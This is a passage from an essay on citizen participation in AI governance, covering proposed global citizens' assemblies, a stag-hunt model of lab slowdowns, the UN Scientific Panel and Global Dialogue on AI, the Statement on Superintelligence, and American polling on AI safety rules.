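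Landemore replies that several models could debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements, and that humans would correct the draft in the later stages. She adds that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and societies later improved them without throwing them away. That comparison is not very reassuring, since the exclusion took generations to correct. A company could use a draft from the first stage to justify releasing open weights before the slower assemblies reached a different conclusion. It would be safer to treat the first stage as a way to find questions for the assemblies.

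In September Landemore and Tang turned to the speed of development. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang think this access could help verify a slowdown, but they think evaluators hired by the laboratories and working within limits the laboratories set will not reassure a rival government. They also want a witness that all sides find credible, and they see their independent assembly in that role.

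Geopolitical rivalry is the main obstacle. Landemore and Tang reply that the race resembles a "stag hunt", a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each person gives up if they expect the others to. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each laboratory, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. If p is the chance that all the others slow down, joining them pays when

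10 × p > 3

A laboratory with one rival needs to be only 30% confident that the rival will slow down before doing so itself. If it has four rivals that decide independently, it needs to be about 74% confident in each, because 0.74⁴ is about 0.3. Outside evaluators can raise that confidence, so verification could determine whether laboratories slow down or race.

But this assumes that nobody gains more by racing alone than by slowing down together. If a government thinks a lead over everyone else is worth 12, racing is the better choice even when it fully trusts its rivals. This is then a prisoner's dilemma, and verification alone will not solve it. At least some American officials seem to value the lead that highly. Austin quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely". Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might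 ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Whether governments agree depends largely on how likely they think ruin is.

An assembly might change what governments want, if voters listened to it. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hope that an assembly could educate millions of people and bring public voices into the debate. When they wrote, organisers were setting up a global assembly that would initially focus on climate change. Its influence on governments would help show what an AI assembly could achieve.

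Critics also question the mandate of people chosen by lot. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's broader case for replacing elected politicians, says she would save the democratic idea "by wringing the democracy out of it". Most people would never serve on a global assembly, and they could not vote its members out. This is a strong objection to an assembly that makes binding decisions, but a weaker one to an assembly that gives advice. Referendums would also let everyone else respond.

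### The United Nations and the Statement on Superintelligence

The United Nations has scientists assess AI before governments meet to discuss it. According to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, the UN's Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers, and all 193 member states backed the resolution creating it. The panel published its first assessment on July 1, 2026, a week before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI. The panel is meant to supply the evidence, and the Dialogue is meant to turn it into direction for policymakers.

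The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to this process. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. At the end of July the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. A week between the scientific report and the governments' meeting is too short for most citizens' juries, so the panel would have to publish earlier, or citizens would have to discuss one year's report in time for the next year's meeting.

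Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can stop a company from releasing a model, which is the weakness of the UN process. Finlay responds that no other body has the UN's international reach. She points to the UN's aviation agency, which governments established in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules and which helped to reduce accidents over time. But she compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed crash tests or even a shared definition of a car. Developing common measurements would therefore be a sensible first job for the UN, and the public could help decide which harms to measure.

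The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is both broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support. Since both conditions must be met, in principle it doesn't matter which comes first. In practice, public support would probably depend on what scientists had concluded, which is a good reason to consult the public again after any consensus emerged.

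Public support is hard to define. It could mean a majority in a poll or a referendum, in one country or in most of them. A single survey would be a poor basis for lifting the ban, because opinion can shift quickly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects campaigners to rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence" if another shocking incident occurs. Support a week after a disaster might be quite different from support a year later. The ban also faces the same rivalry between countries as Landemore and Tang's slowdown, and would need a way to detect violations.

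### What an assembly should leave to experts

All these plans face the objection that ordinary citizens lack expertise. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that assemblies should do only some of the work. It says they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to working out why an AI system has gone wrong, because this takes specialist knowledge and speed, and sharing the details could be dangerous.

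The post suggests that an assembly agree before an emergency on what officials may do, so that they can act quickly within those limits. Afterwards, an assembly can review whether they stayed within them. Before Astra, for example, citizens could have discussed what kinds of behaviour should make a company pause its work. Experts would then have investigated whether the model behaved that way, and citizens would later have examined how OpenAI responded.

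This seems about right, but experts who investigate a failure also make value judgements, starting with what they count as a failure. The later review could catch some of these judgements, but only if the assembly can see which incidents the experts dismissed and can change the rules for next time.

### What people say they want

Recent polls suggest that Americans want independent safety rules and would accept slower progress to get them. The best-known figures come from different polls, and people who quote them do not always give the sample size, full question or interview dates.

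| Subject | Answer | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% would support them | Austin, October 2026 |
| Immediate federal regulation | 57% are in favour | Austin, October 2026 |
| A pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% are in favour | Austin, October 2026 |
| Keeping government safety rules even if development slows | About 80% want this, including almost 80% of Republicans | Wiblin, after the November 2026 elections |
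| The speed of AI progress | 67% say too fast, 2% say too slow | Wiblin, after the November 2026 elections |

The 86% is from a Quinnipiac University poll, and the 57% and 63% are from a *Wall Street Journal* poll. Support this broad is unlikely to come only from the wording of the questions, but the wording makes some results harder to interpret. "Even if it slows down" makes a slowdown sound like a sacrifice, but for the two-thirds who think AI is moving too fast, it is closer to a benefit, so their answers don't show what they would give up for safety. If the question about a pause covered both AI development and data centres, it would also have drawn support from people who mainly object to a data centre near their home.

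*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) addresses who should set the rules, citing a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. Democrats and independents were especially doubtful about the government, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans controlled Washington. Some of that distrust could therefore shift to Republican voters if Democrats won an election. Trusting experts also doesn't mean wanting them to decide everything, since someone can want an independent laboratory to test a model and still want citizens to decide how much risk is acceptable.

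These polls are much less informative about whether people want a direct say. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indicators of how the public might judge different proposals. In Britain's survey on GM food, many people who wanted the public involved did not want to be consulted themselves. People may feel the same way about AI, which would be a reason to choose a small group by lot.

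Voters also have a say through elections, but elections can take a long time to affect policy. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing to the Democrats in November 2026. They won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported a strict AI law, they could need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

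A better survey could describe a new model, explain that independent experts will test it, and ask whether a group of citizens should discuss it before the tests, after them, at both points or not at all. Researchers could randomly split respondents into three equal groups and tell them that the discussion would delay the model by a week, two months or six months, respectively. If support fell sharply as the delay grew, organisers would know roughly how much time the public wanted them to take.
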